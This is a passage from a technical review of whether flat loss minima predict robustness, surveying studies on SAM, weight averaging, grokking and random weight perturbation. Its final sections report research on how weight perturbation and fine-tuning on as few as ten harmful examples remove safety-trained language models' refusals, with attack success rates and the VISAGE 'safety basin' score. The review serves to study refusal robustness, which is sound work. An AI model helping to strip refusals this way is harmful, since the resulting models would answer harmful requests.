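The subgroup problem reappears in Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025). *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares ordinary networks with networks trained using weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimisation, a method designed to find flat minima, with random seeds matched across them. It covers 240 minima on CIFAR-10 for each of two older network designs, as well as vision transformers and other image datasets.

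The regularised networks were often sharper than the ordinary ones, including on measures that rescaling does not affect. They also tended to generalise better, give more accurate confidence estimates and be more robust to perturbations. Flatness correlated strongly with a small generalisation gap among the ordinary networks, but not among those trained with both augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation, so combining the two groups would be misleading. The robustness result covers more than ordinary test accuracy, but it averages over perturbations and does not cover inputs deliberately chosen to cause failures.

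Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects how complicated a function the network has to learn. In artificial two-class problems, they moved the classes closer together so that networks had to draw a tighter boundary. The networks could still classify new points perfectly, but they became sharper. A model that draws a fine distinction between permitted and forbidden requests might look sharp for the same reason, although toy problems alone don't justify that inference.

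The result also depends on how researchers obtain different minima. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the sharp minima that generalised well came from networks trained on more data than the small sample used to measure flatness. The researchers measured flatness by moving the weights in 500 random directions and recording the distance at which the loss crossed a threshold, usually 0.1.

Two other comparisons by Fan and colleagues gave the opposite result. When they varied the batch size, networks in larger low-loss regions had better test accuracy, as Keskar's work would suggest. When they added mislabelled examples to the training data, the networks ended in smaller regions and generalised poorly. A sharp minimum can therefore be a sign that the training data included either more correctly labelled examples or more mislabelled ones. All these comparisons tested accuracy without distribution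 shift, but an assessor who measures sharpness on a fixed sample of examples faces the same ambiguity.

### The same measure under different optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that uses the slope of the loss to update a network's weights. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sharpness predicts the generalisation gap for Muon, a recent optimiser, and for two established ones, SGD and Adam. Čović and colleagues trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10 with each version of each optimiser, using the best settings from an extensive search.

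With a fixed learning rate, adaptive sharpness had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 to 0.69 with the gap within each optimiser, meaning that a straight line accounts for 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap. When the learning rate declined during training, which produced more accurate networks, the correlation disappeared. Average sharpness also did not track the average gap across optimisers.

| Learning rate | Optimiser | Adaptive sharpness (hundredths) | Generalisation gap | Validation accuracy |
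|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon | 0.82 | 0.07 | 90% |
| Fixed | SGD | 2.06 | 0.07 | 80% |
| Fixed | Adam | 1.93 | 0.04 | 87% |
| Declining | Muon | 0.71 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Declining | SGD | 0.32 | 0.06 | 92% |
| Declining | Adam | 0.56 | 0.07 | 92% |

The Muon rows in the table are for the version that normalises its weights. Muon found the flattest minima with a fixed learning rate, but it did not have the smallest gap. With a declining rate, it found the sharpest minima and had the highest accuracy. The choice between gap and error also matters, because at a fixed rate Muon and SGD had the same average gap but SGD made twice as many mistakes on new images.

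The missing correlation under a declining learning rate is weaker evidence against flatness than it may appear, because there was almost no variation in the gap for sharpness to predict. The gap varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points between runs with the same optimiser, compared with about 5 points for SGD at a fixed rate. But this also limits the value of sharpness as a predictor, since a developer is more likely to deploy a well-tuned network than one from an erratic training run. Čović and colleagues did not test shifted images.

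### Measures designed for transformers

Better measures might recover a relationship that adaptive sharpness misses. The geodesic sharpness of da Silva and colleagues tracked the generalisation gap more closely in both the 72 CLIP image classifiers described above and 35 of the BERT language models that differed only by seed. However, the correlations had opposite signs in the two groups. The BERT correlations, 0.28 and 0.38, are about 2.4 and 3.2 times the standard deviation expected by chance with 35 models, so there is probably some relationship, but even at 0.38 geodesic sharpness ranks only 69% of pairs of models correctly.

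The new correlations are all with the generalisation gap on ordinary test data. The BERT result in particular doesn't settle the more important question of whether such measures predict robustness under distribution shift, because these models hardly differ on ordinary examples but differ enormously on HANS. A measure could explain the small differences in the gap without identifying which models rely on the shortcut.

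*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure unaffected by reparameterisation, based on the entropy of the Hessian, which reflects how evenly curvature is spread across directions. The paper reports a strong correlation between this measure and generalisation. Its theory treats changes in the data as changes in the weights, the same doubtful step as in the 2023 theorem on large learning rates, so a strong correlation on ordinary test data would not show whether the measure works under distribution shift.

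### Language models in 2026

Recent work on language models has studied further training more than new inputs. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured the sharpness of five language models at successive stages of pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. They added random noise to the weights and recorded how much the model's predictions changed.

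Sharpness rose during pretraining. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, and the rate was lowered near the end. Their sharpness stayed level while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it fell. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned models from different stages of pretraining and measured how much their scores fell on six tests of general ability. Scores fell more for the later, sharper versions when the fine-tuning learning rate was high. For SmolLM3, the drop in scores grew abruptly at the point where the pretraining learning rate was lowered.

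In this case, flatness is associated with robustness to further training. Rofin and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so they tested whether a model keeps its old abilities after its weights change. An assessor might care about that if customers will fine-tune a model, since it could also lose its refusals. However, the tests did not cover refusals, and the models were small, mostly between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

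The learning rate again complicates the interpretation, because a high rate in pretraining left the model flatter and reduced later forgetting, but a high rate in fine-tuning increased forgetting. Rofin and colleagues call their evidence linking the falling rate to sharpness correlational, apart from what the timing suggests. They also cite Li and colleagues (2024) and Yano and colleagues (2026), who found that, after fine-tuning, sharper language models did worse on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. Those results agree with the flatness argument but conflict with the CLIP results, which is another reason not to assume that a correlation found in one kind of model has the same sign in another.

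*Nexus* (2026) raises a similar problem. Nexus is a pretraining method designed to bring the minima for different tasks closer together. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it also reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue after 50,000 steps to 1.61, compared with 8.33 for a standard optimiser. By the displacement formula given earlier, either closer minima or lower curvature could improve performance on later tasks, and the paper leaves open how much each contributes.

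Some developers may use flatness before these questions are answered. *TuneAhead* (2026) describes a system that uses a short trial run to predict how well a language model will perform after fine-tuning. One of its signals is the average rise in loss under random noise. The paper reports that this signal separates training sets that generalise well from those that lead to overfitting. It also says that flatness "has been consistently linked to generalization performance", but the surveys of image models and BERT did not find a consistent link. The signal may still be useful for comparing training sets for one model, which is a narrower task than predicting behaviour under distribution shift.

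### What follows from a correlation

A correlation across models does not reveal what would happen if a developer made one model flatter. Suppose that each unit of sharpness adds 1 percentage point of error, each unit of learning rate adds 2 points, and raising the learning rate by one unit lowers sharpness by one. Starting from a base error of 10%, three models would look like this:

| Learning rate | Sharpness | Error |
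|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15% |
| 2 | 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 17% |

The flattest model has the highest error, even though sharpness itself is harmful. The negative correlation among the CLIP models therefore does not show that flattening them would make them less robust. Likewise, a positive correlation would not show that flattening improves robustness. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* makes this point about grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after memorising its training data. A flatness measure may change when generalisation begins without causing it.

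Surveys that vary only the seed avoid the learning-rate problem because every model has the same learning rate. Zou and colleagues found the expected relationship between flatness and robustness for rotated digits, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found none for BERT on HANS. Rotation is a mild shift, while HANS exposes a shortcut, but two surveys are too few to show which property of a shift determines whether the relationship appears.

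Surveys are better at ruling out general claims. The CLIP collection shows a consistent negative correlation between flatness and robustness on three shifted test sets, so flatter models are not always more robust. The BERT collection shows that low sharpness does not reliably identify models that avoid a shortcut.

An assessor with a single model would find even a strong correlation hard to use. Tau reflects only the order of models, not the size of the differences between them, so the assessor can't use it to tell whether a model's error on new inputs is 45% or 95%. To estimate error from sharpness, the assessor would need a reference group of similar models, trained in the same way, whose error under the same shift is known. A developer could build such a group only for shifts on which it has test data, and for those it can measure the new model's error directly.

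## Experiments that change flatness on purpose

To test the effect of making a model flatter, researchers have trained some networks towards flat minima, trained others away from them, and added random mutations to finished models. The results can be hard to interpret because every method of changing flatness also changes something else, such as the training data, the size of the weights or the features a network learns.

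### An evolutionary algorithm that approximates gradient descent

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, derived a prediction about neural networks from population genetics and tested it. They started from Gillespie and Orr's mutational landscape model, in which adaptation begins when the environment changes. The organism was well adapted before the change, so its genotype is still far better than almost any other, and only a few mutations can improve it. Each improvement spreads through the whole population before the next appears.

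The corresponding algorithm mutates a network's weights. At each step, it makes copies of the network, adds a different random perturbation to each and measures their losses. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step. Unlike many evolutionary algorithms, this one never averages perturbations from different copies.

If the steps are very small and the loss surface is smooth and sloping, the change in loss depends only on the angle between a step and the direction of steepest descent. The best of many random steps is then the one closest to that direction, so this procedure approaches gradient descent as the number of copies grows without bound.

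Real training is far from this limit. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the steepest one is below one in 10³⁰, and it is even smaller for the network in the experiment, which had 9,854 weights. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that a close match is unnecessary, because gradient descent on small batches does not follow a single direction. With batches of four images, the steps from different batches were most often about 80 degrees apart. Their algorithm reached over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits after 800 steps with only 20 copies per step, although gradient descent does much better on this easy task.

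The match is between single steps, so it does not show that the two methods end at equally flat minima. Survival of the flattest cannot operate in this algorithm, because one genotype takes over before the next mutation appears and the population never spreads over a plateau. If flat minima are more robust here, the reason must lie in how the network works.

### Redundant features and hidden digits

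Kucharavy and colleagues propose that a flat minimum reflects redundancy. A network that recognises a digit by several independent features can still give the right answer when a change in the weights or a smudge on the image removes one of them. This would explain why wide layers tend to flatten minima, as does dropout, which forces a network to learn redundant features. It also implies that flatness should not help with a new kind of digit, because spare ways of recognising a 3 help little in recognising a 9.

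They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with three types of network.

| Type | Dropout | Batch size | Feature maps in first layer | Neurons in hidden layer | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust wide | 25%, plus 10% of inputs | 4 | 16 | 48 | Flat |
| Brittle wide | None | 128 | 16 | 48 | Sharp |
| Brittle narrow | None | 128 | 4 | 12 | Sharp |

Kucharavy and colleagues trained the networks on eight of the ten digits and withheld the other two. They then corrupted 10%, 25% or 50% of the images and features, and separately introduced the withheld digits and continued training. The flat networks were more robust to the corruption. They did no better on the new digits and did not learn them faster, apart from a head start from performing better on the old digits.

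For the new digits, the speed of learning is the more informative result, because a network is unlikely to name a digit it was never trained to name. A simpler explanation than redundancy for the noise result is that dropout on the inputs trains the network on images with missing pixels, which prepares it for corrupted images. Width cannot be the whole explanation, since the brittle network was also wide. But dropout and batch size changed together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of flatness from the effect of either.

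The experiment also tested only one small type of network on one easy task, which is a narrow basis for claims about language models. It is most useful as a counterexample to the idea that a flat minimum brings general robustness. It fits the earlier distinction between slack and disuse in yeast, since redundancy is a form of slack and protects only the abilities a network already has.

### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

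Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, seeks flat minima more directly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the loss at the current weights, w, with the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: the maximum of L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the true maximum would be too slow, so each training step approximates it:

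1. Compute the gradient g, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest at w.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to w and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient.

Each step needs two gradient computations and therefore costs about twice as much as usual.

A loss of ½hx² shows why this favours flatness. As described earlier, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh at each step, where h is the curvature. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* uses an approximation in which SAM multiplies x by 1 − ηh(1 + γh), where γ is ρ divided by a constant used in place of the gradient's size. With η at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, gradient descent can settle at curvatures up to 20 but SAM only at curvatures up to about 12.4, so SAM would leave a minimum with a curvature of 15 where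 gradient descent would stay.

Foret and colleagues reported that SAM improved generalisation on several image collections and in fine-tuning, and that it resisted mislabelled training examples well. Other researchers have since tried flatness-seeking training to protect a language model's refusals. Better generalisation under SAM does not prove that flatness is responsible, because SAM does not always find flat minima. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, even on bowl-shaped (convex) losses, SAM can converge to a sharp minimum when a flat one exists, and that it can generalise poorly. As noted earlier, Mason-Williams and colleagues also found greater sharpness alongside better generalisation.

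SAM may also help by changing which features a network uses. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* cites a 2022 result by Andriushchenko and Flammarion on the diagonal linear networks described earlier. In these networks, SAM favours solutions with a small sum of coefficient sizes, which helps when most features are irrelevant. The paper also cites work by Kaur and colleagues in which SAM lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue without improving generalisation.

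### Averaging weights along a training run

The best-known evidence that flattening helps under distribution shift comes from *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021). Its method builds on stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from several points in one training run. Training tends to end near the edge of a low-loss region, and the average lies closer to its centre.

The final model in SWAD, short for stochastic weight averaging densely, is the plain average of the weights after every step in one stretch of training. The stretch starts when the loss on held-out examples from the training domains first stops falling. It ends when that loss has stayed well above its level at the start of the stretch for several checks in a row, a sign of overfitting.

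Cha and colleagues tested SWAD on five image collections, each divided into domains. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out. The table shows average accuracy on the left-out domains, in per cent.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
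| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| Simple weight averaging | 86.9 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 65.6 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SAM with SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

The gain of 3.6 points over ordinary training is somewhat inflated. The figures for ordinary training come from earlier work that used a third as many steps on DomainNet. When Cha and colleagues reran ordinary training, it averaged 64.2%, which leaves a gain of 2.7 points.

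SWAD also helped on other shifts. For networks trained on ImageNet, it raised accuracy only slightly on ordinary test images, from 76.5% to 77.0%, but more on artistic renditions, from 36.7% to 38.8%, and on images with misleading backgrounds, from 8.7% to 11.8%.

Cha and colleagues compared SWAD with other training methods on PACS to check whether it only made the networks better in general. CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, almost matched SWAD on new images from the training domains (97.6% against 97.7%). On the left-out domains, CutMix scored 83.8%, ordinary training 85.3% and SWAD 87.1%. SWAD also found the flattest minima in every comparison on PACS, measured by the average rise in loss at a fixed distance from the weights. Better accuracy on the training domains therefore does not explain SWAD's gain, but flatness may not fully explain it either, because averaging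 weights changes more than flatness.

### Averaging as a form of ensembling

Later work confirmed that averaging helps but disputed the explanation. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe weight averaging as the best approach then available on DomainBed, the benchmark that Cha and colleagues used. They give three reasons to doubt that flatness accounts for its success:

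- The theorem behind SWAD bounds the loss on a new domain by the worst loss near the weights plus terms that include the distance between the domains. Flatness does nothing to reduce that distance, the same difficulty as in Zou and colleagues' bound.
- SAM targets flatness directly but does worse than averaging on new domains.
- Combining SAM with averaging helps on ordinary test data but not on new domains.

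SWAD's minima on PACS were flatter than SAM's, which may answer the second point. The third is harder to answer. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) finds that SAM's final weights can still lie close to a steep side of the valley, and that averaging along a SAM run moves them to a flatter place. On a task involving computer code, this combination beat either method alone. Cha and colleagues, however, found that it did worse than SWAD alone on new domains, where it should also have helped if flatness were what mattered. They suggest that SAM makes the weights along a run too similar for averaging to help much, which is an explanation based on diversity.

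Ramé and colleagues develop that explanation. When several networks have similar weights, averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions, a technique called ensembling. For squared error, the expected error of an average of M networks is approximately

bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M.

Bias is the error the networks have in common. Variance measures how much one network's prediction differs from the typical prediction, and covariance measures how much the networks err together. The formula has no term for curvature. Suppose the squared bias is 0.05 and the variance is 0.10, so a single network has an error of 0.15. Averaging 20 networks reduces the error to 0.093 if the covariance is 0.04, but only to 0.131 if the covariance is 0.08.

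The formula also predicts that averaging will help when the new inputs look unfamiliar but the correct answers follow the same rule, because networks tend to disagree about such inputs and averaging reduces the resulting variance. But if the relation between inputs and answers changes, the networks make the same mistake and averaging preserves it. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this failure on coloured digits, using a test set that reversed the relation between colour and label found in training. For the same reason, averaging is unlikely to help language models that all rely on the same shortcut.

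They then averaged networks from separate training runs, which differ more than snapshots of one run, and improved on the previous best results on all the real-world datasets in DomainBed. This supports the ensembling account, but flatness may also have contributed, since averaging usually increases it too. Two years later, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) still described the relationship between flatness and performance under distribution shift as unclear.

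### Data augmentation and several kinds of shift

Changing the training images can also flatten a network's loss minimum. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2026) argues that an augmentation should help if some of its altered images lie very close to the originals, in every direction. A network that handles all of these nearby images correctly has a low loss around each original, and from this Yoo and Yoon derive a low loss for nearby weights.

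The conversion has the same gap as the 2023 theorem on large learning rates described earlier, because the matching change in the weights can differ for every image. The final bound, adapted from SWAD, also keeps the term for the distance between the training data and the new data.

They tested five augmentations under two kinds of shift, small adversarial changes and common corruptions such as blur, and measured flatness in three ways. On CIFAR-10, the results broadly fit the theory. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix produced flatter networks on all three measures and cut the error on corrupted images from 30.5% to between 10.6% and 19.7%. DeepAugment and StyleAugment, which rarely produce images close to the originals, gave mixed results on flatness and left the error at about 31%.

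The pattern is less regular on ImageNet. The table shows two of the three flatness measures, for both of which lower means flatter.

| Augmentation | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.70 | 36.8 | 69.4 |
| AugMix | 8.12 | 30.7 | 69.3 |
| DeepAugment | 8.67 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| PixMix | 8.22 | 32.8 | 61.5 |
| RandAugment | 8.76 | 36.3 | 66.9 |
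| StyleAugment | 9.27 | 60.1 | 75.5 |

Kendall's tau between sharpness and error is 0.73 for the worst-case measure and 0.33 for the average-case one. With only six networks, tau would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 even if sharpness and error were unrelated, so the worst-case result is suggestive and the average-case result could easily be chance. AugMix is a clear exception, since it flattened the network on both measures without reducing the error.

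Flatness did not reliably predict robustness to deliberate attacks. Yoo and Yoon added AugMix to adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the combination produced a flatter network on all three measures than adversarial training alone, and error on corrupted images fell from 24.1% to 15.4%. The network also did better against attacks that limit the total size of the change to an image, but its error rose from 94.6% to 98.4% against attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

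Augmentation is a weak test of whether flatness causes robustness, even when the two improve together. It trains a network to ignore particular alterations to its inputs, which could improve robustness and flatten the minimum independently.

### Delayed generalisation as a test of necessity

If flatness is necessary for generalisation, then preventing it should prevent generalisation. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested this using grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. The delay lets researchers see which properties change at the same time as generalisation.

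The first experiment used a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Relative flatness improved sharply around the time the network began to generalise. Neural collapse, a tight clustering of the network's internal features by class, had already begun during memorisation.

Han and colleagues then penalized neural collapse and flatness separately during training. Preventing neural collapse left accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images unchanged. Penalizing flatness reduced accuracy on those images from about 78% to about 60%, and on a subset of ImageNet from about 43% to 38%. Accuracy recovered when they removed the flatness penalty partway through training. The neural collapse result is a useful control because it shows that interfering with training does not always lower accuracy.

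The recovery is less clear evidence, because Han and colleagues also applied standard regularisation after removing the penalty. They acknowledge that the penalty conflicts with the ordinary loss, because the loss rewards confident predictions and the penalty works only when the network is uncertain. They also note that encouraging extra flatness barely improves generalisation. So even if some level of flatness is necessary for generalisation, checking for it would be of limited use to an assessor, since ordinary training usually reaches that level.

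A more basic objection is that the penalty uses a proxy for flatness that Opazo showed can differ between two versions of a classifier that give identical answers. In all 45 of Opazo's paired tests, two such versions gave different answers after a single training step with the penalty. The penalty therefore does more than change the flatness of the function. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, Opazo reproduced the loss of accuracy and the recovery, but the delay after memorisation was inconsistent. The experiments do not establish whether flatness itself is necessary.

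*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* tests the opposite intervention, encouraging flatness during grokking. It trains small transformers on modular addition with SAM, weight decay, both or neither. Networks trained with SAM alone became much flatter but continued to memorise, while those trained with weight decay alone generalised. Using both led to generalisation in as little as a quarter of the passes through the training data needed with weight decay alone. Each SAM step takes about twice as much computation, so adding SAM at most roughly halves the total computation.

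The paper's explanation applies the stability limits above to a memorising network like Wen and colleagues', which has a separate neuron for each training example. Weight decay shrinks the network's incoming weights, which makes the memorising minimum sharper in the relevant range. For inputs of length 30, the Hessian trace rises from about 12 to 32 as the scale of those weights falls from 3 to 1. As the minimum sharpens, SAM cannot stay there as long as gradient descent can, so it leaves memorisation earlier. In this account, small weights favour the solution that generalises, and the search for flatness only speeds up the move to it.

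All of these grokking results concern new examples of the same kind as the training data. They do not test distribution shift.

### Random mutations of large pretrained models

The closest language-model equivalent of mutating an organism is adding random noise to all the weights and testing the resulting models. Gan and Isola (2026) did this in *Neural Thickets* with Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each task, they measured the share of random perturbations that improved the score by a given margin. That share rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks most perturbations helped.

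Gan and Isola tested 500 perturbed versions of a pretrained model on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. The versions that did best on one task often did worse on others, and their rankings differed more from task to task when the original model was larger. Gan and Isola describe the region of weight space around a large pretrained model as a thicket of specialists.

They used this to build a training method without gradients. It creates several thousand mutants, tests them on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, although each answer takes more computation because 50 models have to run. Some of the gain was only better formatting. On school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, 19.0 percentage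 points of the final accuracy came from answers that the original model had got right but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without mutating the weights. They kept the model frozen and changed only its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Each member added its own fixed set of random numbers to these scores, so it always slightly favoured some tokens over others. Selection and voting worked as before. They also tried plain sampling, which takes a vote among several answers from the original model without selecting any members. The table gives the percentage accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model.

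| Task | Original model | Mutated weights | Frozen model, altered scores | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

The mutated-weight figures come from 5,000 candidates and the frozen-model figures from 1,000. When both methods had 5,000 candidates, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better in three of the other six. On strong models, sampling and voting alone accounted for much of the gain. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose individual answers were less reliable.

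They also tested image classifiers under distribution shift, measuring accuracy on the region or group where it was lowest. On satellite images, mutating the weights of the main network raised this accuracy by 1.0 point, while altering the frozen classifier's output scores raised it by 6.2. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the gains were 0.3 and 5.0 points. A simple formula that corrected how often the classifier chose each class produced most or all of the larger gains. The classifier had been choosing some classes too often, and correcting this did not require a better representation of the images.

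### A peak for one task and a slope for another

Kucharavy and colleagues' digit network ended training at something like a fitness peak. Before training, about half of random changes improved the network, but after training, every change they tried made it worse. This description fits large language models less well, since many random changes improve their scores on particular tasks.

Gan and Isola explain how this is compatible with a flat minimum. Pretraining lowers the average loss over many kinds of text, and that average can be flat even where the losses on individual kinds of text are not. Suppose a model has two equally weighted tasks, and a small change in the weights lowers the loss on one by 0.1 and raises it on the other by 0.1. The average loss does not change, so the minimum looks flat in that direction even though the loss on each task changes.

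Dufour and colleagues' results weaken the claim that nearby weights contain experts with different ways of reasoning, but they do not show that the original model is on a peak. A vote can beat the original model even if no single voter does, so the success of voting is little evidence for or against a peak. How often single mutants beat the original by a clear margin is better evidence, and Dufour and colleagues did not dispute those measurements. They tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, and they accept that useful structure may exist near the pretrained weights.

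They also found that, at the noise level they used, a first-order approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in a model's preferred next token. The model's outputs thus shift roughly in proportion to the noise, even if its average training loss barely changes. Refusing harmful requests is only one of the model's many behaviours, so a flat average loss doesn't rule out that a small change to the weights would weaken it.

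## Perturbing the weights of safety-trained language models

Developers need to know how often a safety-trained model refuses harmful requests, but average training loss is a poor measure of this. Several research groups have perturbed the weights of such models and counted refusals directly. They found that the models still refuse after a good deal of random noise is added to the weights, but can stop refusing after fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples.

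### Why refusals and loss have different landscapes

The average loss can be flat even when the loss on one behaviour rises steeply, as in the earlier example with two tasks. A rise in the loss on refusals is especially easy to miss because harmful requests are a small part of the training text. If they make up one example in a thousand, a change in the weights that raises the loss on them by 1 raises the average by only 0.001.

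Loss and refusals also respond differently to the same perturbation on the same request. Suppose a model scores refusing and complying, and does whichever scores higher. If refusing leads by m, the loss on the refusal is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Cutting the lead from 5 to 1 raises this loss 47-fold, from 0.007 to 0.313, but the model still refuses. It complies if a perturbation moves the lead from 0.5 to −0.5, although this only doubles the loss, from 0.47 to 0.97. The attack success rate therefore stays at zero until complying outscores refusing on some requests, and it then jumps if most requests have similar leads.

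*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares each model's loss on harmful content before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the losses before and after had a correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.014 on examples from the fine-tuning task. Yet the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0 to 24.7%. Bach and colleagues take the high correlation as a sign that fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanisms in place. But a correlation is unaffected by a shift that all the losses share, and such a shift can be enough to turn many refusals into compliance.

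### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, mapped refusals around four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they:

1. drew a random number for every weight, which together define a direction
2. rescaled the direction in each layer until it was as long as the layer's own weights
3. moved the weights a distance α along it, so that an α of 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of its length
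4. sent the altered model 80 harmful requests and counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker
5. repeated this in 20 steps of α between −0.5 and 0.5.

The rescaling serves a similar purpose to adaptive sharpness, since it makes distances comparable between models whose layers have different scales.

The attack success rate barely changed near the original weights, but further out it rose almost vertically until the model refused nothing. Peng and colleagues found this shape in all four models and named it the safety basin. A larger, 13-billion-parameter version of one model had a wider basin. In contrast, LLaMA2-7B's scores on three exam subjects, used to test general ability, changed gradually as they perturbed its weights. In one subject, a slightly perturbed model did a little better than the original.

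Counting refusal phrases can misclassify gibberish as unsafe, because gibberish contains no refusal. Peng and colleagues checked for this and found that LLaMA2 wrote fluently up to a distance of about 0.4. At −0.25 along one direction, it solved a simple arithmetic problem but began to comply with a request that the original model had refused. The edge of the basin therefore reflects a real loss of refusals, although counting phrases also classifies broken models as unsafe in the outermost part of the range. The basin also appeared with an automated safety classifier in place of refusal phrases, and with a second set of requests.

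### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarise a basin in a score called VISAGE. If S(α) is the attack success rate in per cent at distance α, then

VISAGE = the average of 100 − S(α) for α between −0.5 and 0.5, over points where S(α) is below 100.

They average the result over three random directions, which gave nearly the same answer as eight.

Taken literally, the condition at the end of the formula excludes every point beyond the basin's edge, so a high VISAGE score need not mean a wide basin. Suppose one basin has an attack success rate of 0 up to a distance of 0.1 and 100% beyond it, while another stays at 0 up to 0.4. Both would score 100. If the formula counted the points beyond the edge as zeros, the scores would be 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

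The table compares the scores with results from an ordinary test of 520 harmful requests. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. LLaMA3 has no system prompt of its own, so its usual score comes from running it with LLaMA2's.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, out of 520 | VISAGE with the usual system prompt | VISAGE without a system prompt |
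|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 2 | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1 | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 6 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Vicuna-7B, version 1.5 | 13 | 77.4 | 73.6 |

Peng and colleagues point out that the attack success rates are close together, between 0.2% and 2.5%, while VISAGE separates the models more clearly. But both measures rank the models in the same order except for LLaMA2 and LLaMA3, which differ by only one request out of 520 on the ordinary test. Four models are too few to show that VISAGE adds anything to an ordinary test with enough requests.

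### VISAGE and safety after fine-tuning

VISAGE is meant to predict how well a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning when the customer's data is unknown. Peng and colleagues tested this on only two of the four models. They fine-tuned each on small sets of harmful examples and measured the attack success rate on the 520 requests.

| Harmful training examples | LLaMA2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
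| 10 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| 50 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| 100 | 95.4 | 96.7 |

LLaMA2 has the higher VISAGE score and stayed slightly safer at every step, as predicted. (In this comparison, the paper gives Vicuna a score of 73.3 instead of 77.4, which does not change the order.) But with only two models, a meaningless score would have a 50% chance of predicting the right order. The models' attack success rates also differed by only 1 to 4 percentage points, while ten harmful examples raised both rates by more than 80 points. A developer could not have anticipated that increase from LLaMA2's high score.

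Mixing 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones kept the attack success rate at 1.3% or less. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model remains safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside the basin. This is close to true by definition, because the basin is where the model still refuses. A developer needs to know in advance whether a given round of fine-tuning will move the model out of the basin.

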